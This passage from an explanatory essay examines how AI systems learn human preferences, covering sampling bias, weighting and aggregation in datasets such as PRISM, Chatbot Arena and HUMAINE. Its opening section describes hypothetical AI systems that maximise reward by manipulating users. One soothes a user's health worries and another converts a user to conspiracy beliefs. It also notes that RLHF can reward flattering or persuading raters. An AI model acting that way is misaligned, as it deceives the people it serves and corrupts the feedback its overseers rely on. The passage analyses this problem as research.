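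Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat more healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her some. The assistant can respect what she wanted then or what she wants now. Her two requests resemble Bernheim and Rangel's choices made in advance and in the moment, except that the assistant may have influenced the later one. If it was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, it could have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because she is easier to please without them.

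To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of an AI system that acts step by step to earn rewards. They write θ for a person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Her reward for an action a that leads from situation s to situation s′ depends on that state, and the action can change the state as well as the situation:

reward: R_θ(s, a, s′)

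what happens next: T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In the simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he values being shown one at −100, but seeing one turns him into a believer who values each later one at +100. If the system adds up his reactions as they occur, showing him one at every step gives a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. Converting him therefore gives the highest total for any plan of three steps or more. Bob would object to the whole plan at the start but want it to continue once he was converted.

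A retest would not reveal the problem. Once Bob believes conspiracy theories, he will ask for them every time, so his test-retest agreement could be perfect. He might also approve of the change on reflection, because he would reflect with his new beliefs.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences the system should serve. Each has an attraction and a serious difficulty.

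| Preferences that count | Attraction | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Her earliest ones | Changing her later wants should bring the system no reward | It holds her to views she has outgrown |
| Her latest ones | People often judge better in hindsight | It rewards the system for changing her mind by any means |
| Those she has at each moment | She is the one living through that moment | The system gains by making her easier to please, as with Bob |
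| Those she has now, looking one step ahead | The system cannot plan to change her | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Those she would have had without the system | She can develop naturally | The system has no reason to help her do better than that |
| Those she has at each moment, provided the system does not affect how they develop | It rules out influence | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
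| One set that the designers consider correct | It gives a clear target | Somebody has to choose the set |
| All that she might come to have | None of her possible selves is worse off than without the system | Doing nothing may be the only option that qualifies |

Giving priority to a person's earlier preferences can lead to a result the person comes to hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If his assistant encourages him to become one, he will dislike the life. An assistant that serves only his original ambition will keep him working as a poet, however unhappy he becomes.

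Current training methods apply such rules, even if nobody chose them. Carroll and colleagues liken recommender systems that maximise engagement over time to the rule that counts a person's preferences at each moment, because each click reflects her state of mind when she clicks. They liken standard RLHF to the rule that counts the latest preferences, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered them or persuaded them of something false.

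The examples are deliberately simple, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows how people's preferences will change. Their analysis proves that each rule can fail, but doesn't show how often it would fail in practice. The mathematics also can't determine which influence is acceptable. Most people would object to the change in Bob but approve if the same numbers described a tutor who gets a reluctant pupil to enjoy algebra.

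Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. A platform could estimate a feature's influence by withholding it from a random group of users and asking both groups the same questions months later. The average difference between the groups' answers would show how far the feature had changed people's preferences. The platform would still have to decide which group's preferences to serve, and it could not settle that from either group's choices.

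## Which people and situations the records cover

A log of choices records a sample of people, such as the 1,500 who scored chatbots' answers for PRISM, and a sample of situations. A situation includes the question a person asked, the answers they could choose from and what depended on the choice. A developer who trains a model on the log usually wants to predict what other people will choose in other situations, but the log may represent people well and situations badly, or the reverse.

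### Weighting a sample to match a population

Suppose that 80% of a sample belongs to group A and 20% to group B. In group A 70% of people choose option X, and in group B 30% do. The raw figure for the sample is

0.80 × 70% + 0.20 × 30% = 62%

If the two groups are equally large in the population, the sample contains too many people from group A. Post-stratification corrects this by weighting each group's average by the group's share of the population:

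0.50 × 70% + 0.50 × 30% = 50%

The population shares have to come from another source, usually a census. The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it counts each answer from group B four times as much as each answer from group A. With 1,000 people in the sample, the standard error rises from 1.5 to 1.8 points.

Weighting assumes that the sampled members of each group choose as the rest of the group would. Suppose the sample came from a website for AI enthusiasts, and 30% of the sampled members of group B chose X, but 45% of the whole group would. The true figure for the population is then 57.5%, but weighting still gives 50%, and recruiting more people from the same website would not help. Weighting also cannot account for a group with no sampled members, because there is no average to weight. The analyst has to leave that group out or assume that it resembles another one.

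Good surveys depend on the same assumption. Pew Research Center recruits its American panel at random, and 87% of the panelists it invited to a survey in February 2026 responded. The response rate falls to 3% if we also count people who declined to join the panel or later left it. The survey included extra Asian adults to measure their opinions more precisely, then weighted their answers down to match their share of the population. Its margin of error of 1.6 points accounts for chance in who was selected, but not for any differences between the 3% and other people of the same age, education and ethnicity.

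### Who supplied the main records

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to recruit a wider range of raters than usual. They used Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for research. In Britain and the United States, they sought samples of 300 that matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate national studies so that the countries with the most Prolific workers would not fill all the places. The full sample still skews white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

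*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which is much larger but covers only five countries. The annotators worked for a data-labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour, and 66% of their comparisons are in languages other than English. Of the 3,603 annotators, 2,215 belong to subsets that the researchers balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

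The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018. Visitors chose to take part, and those who gave personal details were mostly young, male and college-educated.

Chatbot Arena's operators have even less information about the people who vote there. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes the site as free and open to anyone without registration. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) counted about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted more than 3 million. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that the public log identifies each voter by a code derived from a network address. A family may share one address, and one person may vote from several. The log gives no ages or nationalities,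 so nobody can use it to post-stratify the votes.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) criticise Arena for relying on self-selected voters. They work for Prolific, which sells an alternative, but their criticism is fair. For their project, HUMAINE, they recruited people from 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the results to match the census.

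| Record | People | Where they come from | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500, paid | Born in 75 countries | Chatbot answers in 8,011 conversations |
| Community Alignment | 3,603, paid | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Sets of four answers, giving 233,319 comparisons |
| Moral Machine | Millions, unpaid | 233 countries and territories | About 40 million choices of whom to spare |
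| Chatbot Arena | Over 90,000 by January 2024, unpaid | Unknown; 77% of conversations in English | Pairs of answers from anonymous models |
| HUMAINE | 23,404, paid | United States and Britain | Pairs of chatbots, after at least three exchanges |

Groups of people disagreed in every record that identifies them. In HUMAINE, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's model Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55, while in Britain it came second and tenth in the same age groups.

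In PRISM, an older Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. These shifts are less reliable than those in HUMAINE. Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 participants gave noticeably different rankings, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) that the data cover only one African country.

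The Moral Machine found a weaker preference for sparing the young over the old in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries. A mostly Latin American cluster had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

### What people ask for in their own words

The PRISM survey also asked participants to write two to five sentences about how an AI system should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the 1,500 answers by the values they mention. Truthfulness appeared in 49%, friendliness and kindness in 23%, and usefulness and politeness in 22% each. Two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49.

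Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that different people want different things. The percentages exaggerate the disagreement, though, because participants' answers averaged only 40 words and, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale accept, people may leave out whatever they take for granted. Someone who does not mention truthfulness is unlikely to want lies. When the same participants used sliders elsewhere in the survey to rate how important it was that answers be factual, fluent and helpful, the averages were between 86 and 89 out of 100. Truthfulness therefore appears to have the support of nearly everyone when the survey lists it, compared with about half of people when it does not.

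Opposite requests are better evidence of disagreement. The table shows two features that some participants wanted and others rejected. Guardrails are limits on what an AI system will say or do.

| Feature | Mentioned by | Of those, wanted it | Mixed | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour | 15% | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Guardrails | 11% | 65% | 11% | 23% |

People who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted to hear every side and judge for themselves, and some wanted unpopular claims that they thought AI systems were suppressing. One participant asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda. If this person and an immunologist were both asked which of two answers was more truthful, they could pick different ones.

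Some requests varied with participants' backgrounds. Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than others to ask for friendliness, and people with graduate degrees were 10.7 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. Participants from the Nordic countries were 19.2 points more likely to ask for an AI system that adapts to the user or the occasion. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had no hypotheses in advance and tested many combinations, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

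### Simulated members of missing groups

A language model could in principle simulate answers from a group that a survey failed to reach, but only if it is accurate for that group, which good overall accuracy does not guarantee. Pew Research Center has tested simulated respondents but does not use them in its reports. It notes that they tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate disagreement. Futurism describes a polling test in which the errors for subgroups were so large that the test's author would not trust simulated answers for any key group.

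Older people may also be poorly represented. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites research in which adults over 65 were among the groups least represented by the opinions models express by default. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a preregistered test in which simulated people reproduced group differences on three of four dimensions, but not on ideology. In the earlier pilot, the simulation correctly predicted which ideological side would score higher on only 12 of 32 questions, which is worse than chance.

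In the same test, simulated people agreed with one another more than real people do. One reason is that a model often receives only demographic details. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) points out that the model then cannot tell apart two people with the same details.

Researchers disagree about whether models also shrink the differences between groups. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, tested 14 models on American survey data and found that they made groups look too similar. The models preserved differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality. The errors were worst for religion and ethnic origin. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports the opposite. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real people, but 60–69%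 among simulated people.

Both findings can be true, because the share of variation that group membership explains also depends on how much people within each group differ. Suppose two equally large groups average 45 and 55 on a 100-point question, with a standard deviation of 25 within each group. Group membership explains 4% of the variation. A model might bring the averages closer, to 47 and 53, but give members of the same group nearly identical answers, with a standard deviation of 3. Group membership would then explain 50% of the variation, so the groups would be more stereotyped even though their averages were more alike.

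Wang and colleagues also tested what causes the simulated differences between groups. They gave each model a real person's earlier answers with a randomly chosen demographic profile from someone else. The group differences in the model's new answers matched the assigned profile more than the real person. A model can therefore reproduce a known difference between religious and secular people by reacting to the label, and still be wrong about what people in those groups think. Adding such answers to a sample that lacks religious people would represent them with a stereotype.

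### Display effects that differ between groups

Post-stratification adjusts the choices people made under one display. To also remove the display's effect, an analyst needs to know how strong that effect is in each group. In the earlier worked example, people chose answer A 70% of the time when it came first, and removing the order effect reduced this to 58%. In a population whose choices do not depend on order, 70% would already be correct, and the same correction would introduce a 12-point error.

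de Bresser and Knoef (2025), in *Different defaults affect different groups differently*, measured such differences in a randomised survey experiment on Dutch pensions. Participants could keep their contributions as they were, suspend them or double them, for one, three or five years. Making a three-year suspension the default raised the share who chose it by 22 percentage points, and a default of doubling contributions for three years had the same overall effect.

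The suspension default most influenced people with low incomes and high pension entitlements, while the doubling default most influenced patient people who do not procrastinate, especially impulsive ones. An analyst who knew only the two averages might assume that a default shifts choices by 22 points whichever option it favours, and apply that figure to the wrong people. The effect on savings also depended on what each person would have chosen without the default. For example, someone who would otherwise have suspended contributions for five years saves more under a three-year suspension.

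These choices were made in a survey. However, the working paper behind the article, *Heterogeneous Default Effects on Retirement Saving*, describes the sample as representative of the Dutch population. Zijlstra, de Bresser and Knoef (2020) add in *The Effects of Nudging on Pension Savings Decisions* that people whom a default may not suit choose it as often as others do. A large default effect in a group is therefore poor evidence that its members wanted the default option.

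If the effect is known for each group, an analyst can carry it to a new population in the same way as an average:

effect in the new population = Σ (effect in each group × the group's share of the new population)

Suppose a default raises enrolment by 30 points among low-paid employees and by 10 points among the well-paid. In a firm with equal numbers of each, the overall effect is 20 points. For a firm where 80% are low-paid, weighting each group's effect by its share of employees gives a prediction of 26 points. This requires that the default has the same effect on each group in both firms, that both firms record pay, and that the first firm employs people at every pay level found in the second.

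The requirement of equal effects is the hardest to meet. At the American firm that Goldin and Reck studied, automatic enrolment raised participation by 37 percentage points, and the default influenced low-paid employees most. Weighting the firm's employees to resemble a low-paid workforce elsewhere would therefore predict an even larger effect. But Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter report in *Opt-in or Opt-out?* that when Germany began automatically enrolling low-paid employees in its public pension, participation rose by only 23 points and most of them opted out. They found that a default has less influence when people gain little by saving, have simple options and can leave easily. A forecast for Germany would have needed data on these conditions as well as on pay.

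### Situations as a second sample

Analysts can weight situations as well as people. PRISM asked each participant for two open conversations on any subject, two about their values and two about controversial subjects, so two thirds of the record concerns values and controversy. The subject affects which model people prefer. Zephyr did well in controversial conversations but not in open ones, and Claude 2 showed the reverse.

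Suppose people choose model A over model B 60% of the time when they discuss values or controversies and 40% of the time otherwise. Model A would win 53% of comparisons in PRISM's mix of conversations, but only 42% in everyday use if a tenth of that use concerns values or controversies. To correct for this difference, a developer needs a record of what people use chatbots for, just as correcting for who took part requires census data.

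Weighting fails when the record contains no comparable situation. Few of these records include a choice with serious consequences. PRISM's chatbots had to answer in 50 words or fewer, and nobody had to bear the consequences of the advice. Effects found in research settings can also be smaller or undetectable in ordinary life. Information about running costs changed what people would pay for light bulbs online but had no detectable effect in shops, and the average nudge had a much smaller effect in government trials than in academic journals.

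*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared what people say about chatbots with what they do. Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants returned and talked to four models at once without knowing which was which. Their ratings and the amounts they said they would pay identified the same favourite 72% of the time. The study also measured behaviour, by which model a person spoke to first and how much they wrote to it. Explicit judgments like these ratings agreed with behaviour only 30–39% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance. People may write more to a chatbot that keeps misunderstanding them, so the low agreement does not prove that the ratings were wrong. But training a model on message counts would lead to different conclusions than training it on ratings.

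The follow-up also gives some evidence that recorded preferences can apply to later choices and new topics. The researchers had used the 2023 ratings to train two of the four models, and in 2025 people chose both more often than the untrained one. The advantage extended to conversations about emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. Part of the advantage came from length, since each additional 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. The test also involved the same people as in 2023, and only about a third of them came back.

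### Few options and forced answers

A choice reveals a preference only among the options on offer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, and others would want secular advice. If all the answers offered are secular, the record will not show that anybody wanted a religious one.

To measure what such records miss, Zhang and colleagues commissioned a separate, representative survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries. Participants chose among four AI-generated answers to everyday requests. The researchers had selected three of the four to cover different values, such as tradition or personal freedom. Opinions varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, and nearly all of the models' English answers favoured secular values and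 self-expression. Only 41% of people had preferences within the range of the models' answers.

On average, only 15% of sets of four answers drawn at random from one model included a traditional answer. This rose to 60% when the researchers asked the model for four answers that represent diverse values. Models trained on the more varied answers could learn preferences that models trained on PRISM's original answers could not. A language model made the choices in this training test, so the test shows what a model can learn from a record, not how often real raters would choose a traditional answer.

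Requiring people to choose also hides whether they had a preference. HUMAINE let participants declare a tie, which they did in 10% of comparisons when asked which model was better overall, but in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. Suppose 80% of the people who see a difference prefer the first model on trust. If everyone else had to choose and split evenly, the first model would win 60.5% of the votes. This would look like mild support from most people, even though it came from strong support among a minority and indifference among the rest. People who see no difference may also pick whichever answer comes first, which would add a display effect.

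The Moral Machine made its visitors choose whom a self-driving car should spare. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later let people say that a car should treat lives equally, most preferred that it ignore gender, age and status. The original data show real differences between countries in forced choices, but they don't show that people want cars to apply those preferences.

The date of a choice can matter too. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, even among votes with the same voter code. During 2024, the share of decisive votes that went to the stronger model stayed level. People had apparently become harder to please as AI improved, without changing their minds about which answer was better. A comparison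 from 2023 may therefore still be useful even if a verdict of "acceptable" from the same day is out of date. Chen and colleagues could use the drift in votes on other unchanged models to remove most of the drift from one model's votes.

### Removing raters changes the sample

Developers often drop raters who contradict themselves, as in the experiments with PRISM and PluriHarms described earlier. This improves consistency but changes who is in the sample. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and 70% of A and 30% of B choose X, as before. If a consistency check removes 10% of group A and 40% of group B, group A makes up 60% of the remaining raters. Support for X then rises from 50% to 54%, although nobody has changed their mind.

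Weighting can restore the balance between the groups, but it cannot replace the people in group B who failed the check, and they may be the ones who saw little difference between the options. In HUMAINE, people over 55 declared ties in 12.5% of comparisons, compared with 9.7% for people under 35. If people who see no difference also answer less consistently when they have to choose, a strict check would remove a larger share of older people than of younger people.

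Careless raters can distort results, but screening them out can also remove genuine raters. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) calculates that if 10% of Arena votes were careless, two of the three models it examined could move five places in the ranking. But it finds that careless votes often look the same as honest votes on close calls. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three ways of screening out fake survey respondents. Matching people to the voter file, one of the three, made the results less accurate because it removed genuine respondents. A developer who excludes raters can at least report the results with and without them, and which groups they came from.

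### When an average hides a conflict

An analyst with a perfect sample and correct weights would still have to combine the answers. A population figure of 50% could mean that everyone is undecided, or that half the population firmly wants something the other half firmly rejects. A reward model trained on pooled comparisons gives the two options equal scores in both cases.

How strongly people feel can also change the result. Suppose 70% of people slightly prefer a warm answer to a plain one and 30% strongly dislike the warm one.

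| | Warm answer, out of 100 | Plain answer, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (70% of people) | 70 | 60 |
| Minority (30% of people) | 20 | 60 |
| Average | 55 | 60 |

The warm answer wins 70% of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model gives it the higher score. The plain answer has the higher average rating and is much better for the minority. Comparisons alone do not reveal this because they record only which answer a person prefers. Ratings also show the size of the preference, but averaging them assumes that 20 points mean the same to everyone, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

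Their own simulations, in which small random groups of Americans each chose one chatbot for everybody, show a similar conflict. Groups of 100 white people chose chatbots that suited the whole population better on average than those chosen by representative groups of 100, but non-white people were worse off. No chatbot had more than a 45% chance of being a person's favourite when shown beside three others.

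Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that one reward model cannot satisfy people who want opposite things, and they favour AI systems that adapt to different values. The *PRISM-X* experiment gives some support to averaging. The model trained on everyone's pooled ratings was the favourite in 28.5% of trials, compared with 31.8% for the one that also adapted to each person's ratings, so most of the benefit came from the pooled data. But both models had learned from PRISM, and Zhang and colleagues found that its answers offered little choice between values. The small gain from adapting to each person may reflect the values missing from those answers as much as what people have in common.

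Voting theory offers alternatives to a single score. Suppose a third of people rank three models A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Bradley-Terry scores all three equally, as it would if everyone were indifferent. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a maximal lottery, which chooses among options at random, with probabilities set so that no option would beat the lottery in a majority vote. Here each model has a one-third chance. This avoids imposing a ranking on the cycle, but many people still get a model they did not want.

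Giving each person a different system resolves only some conflicts. Someone who finds a human-like chatbot creepy can have a plain one without affecting anybody who prefers a chatbot that acts like a friend. But the choice of guardrails can affect people who never chose the settings, because a chatbot can help its user harm someone else. Even a representative count of the users who want fewer restrictions doesn't settle how much weight those other people's interests should have.
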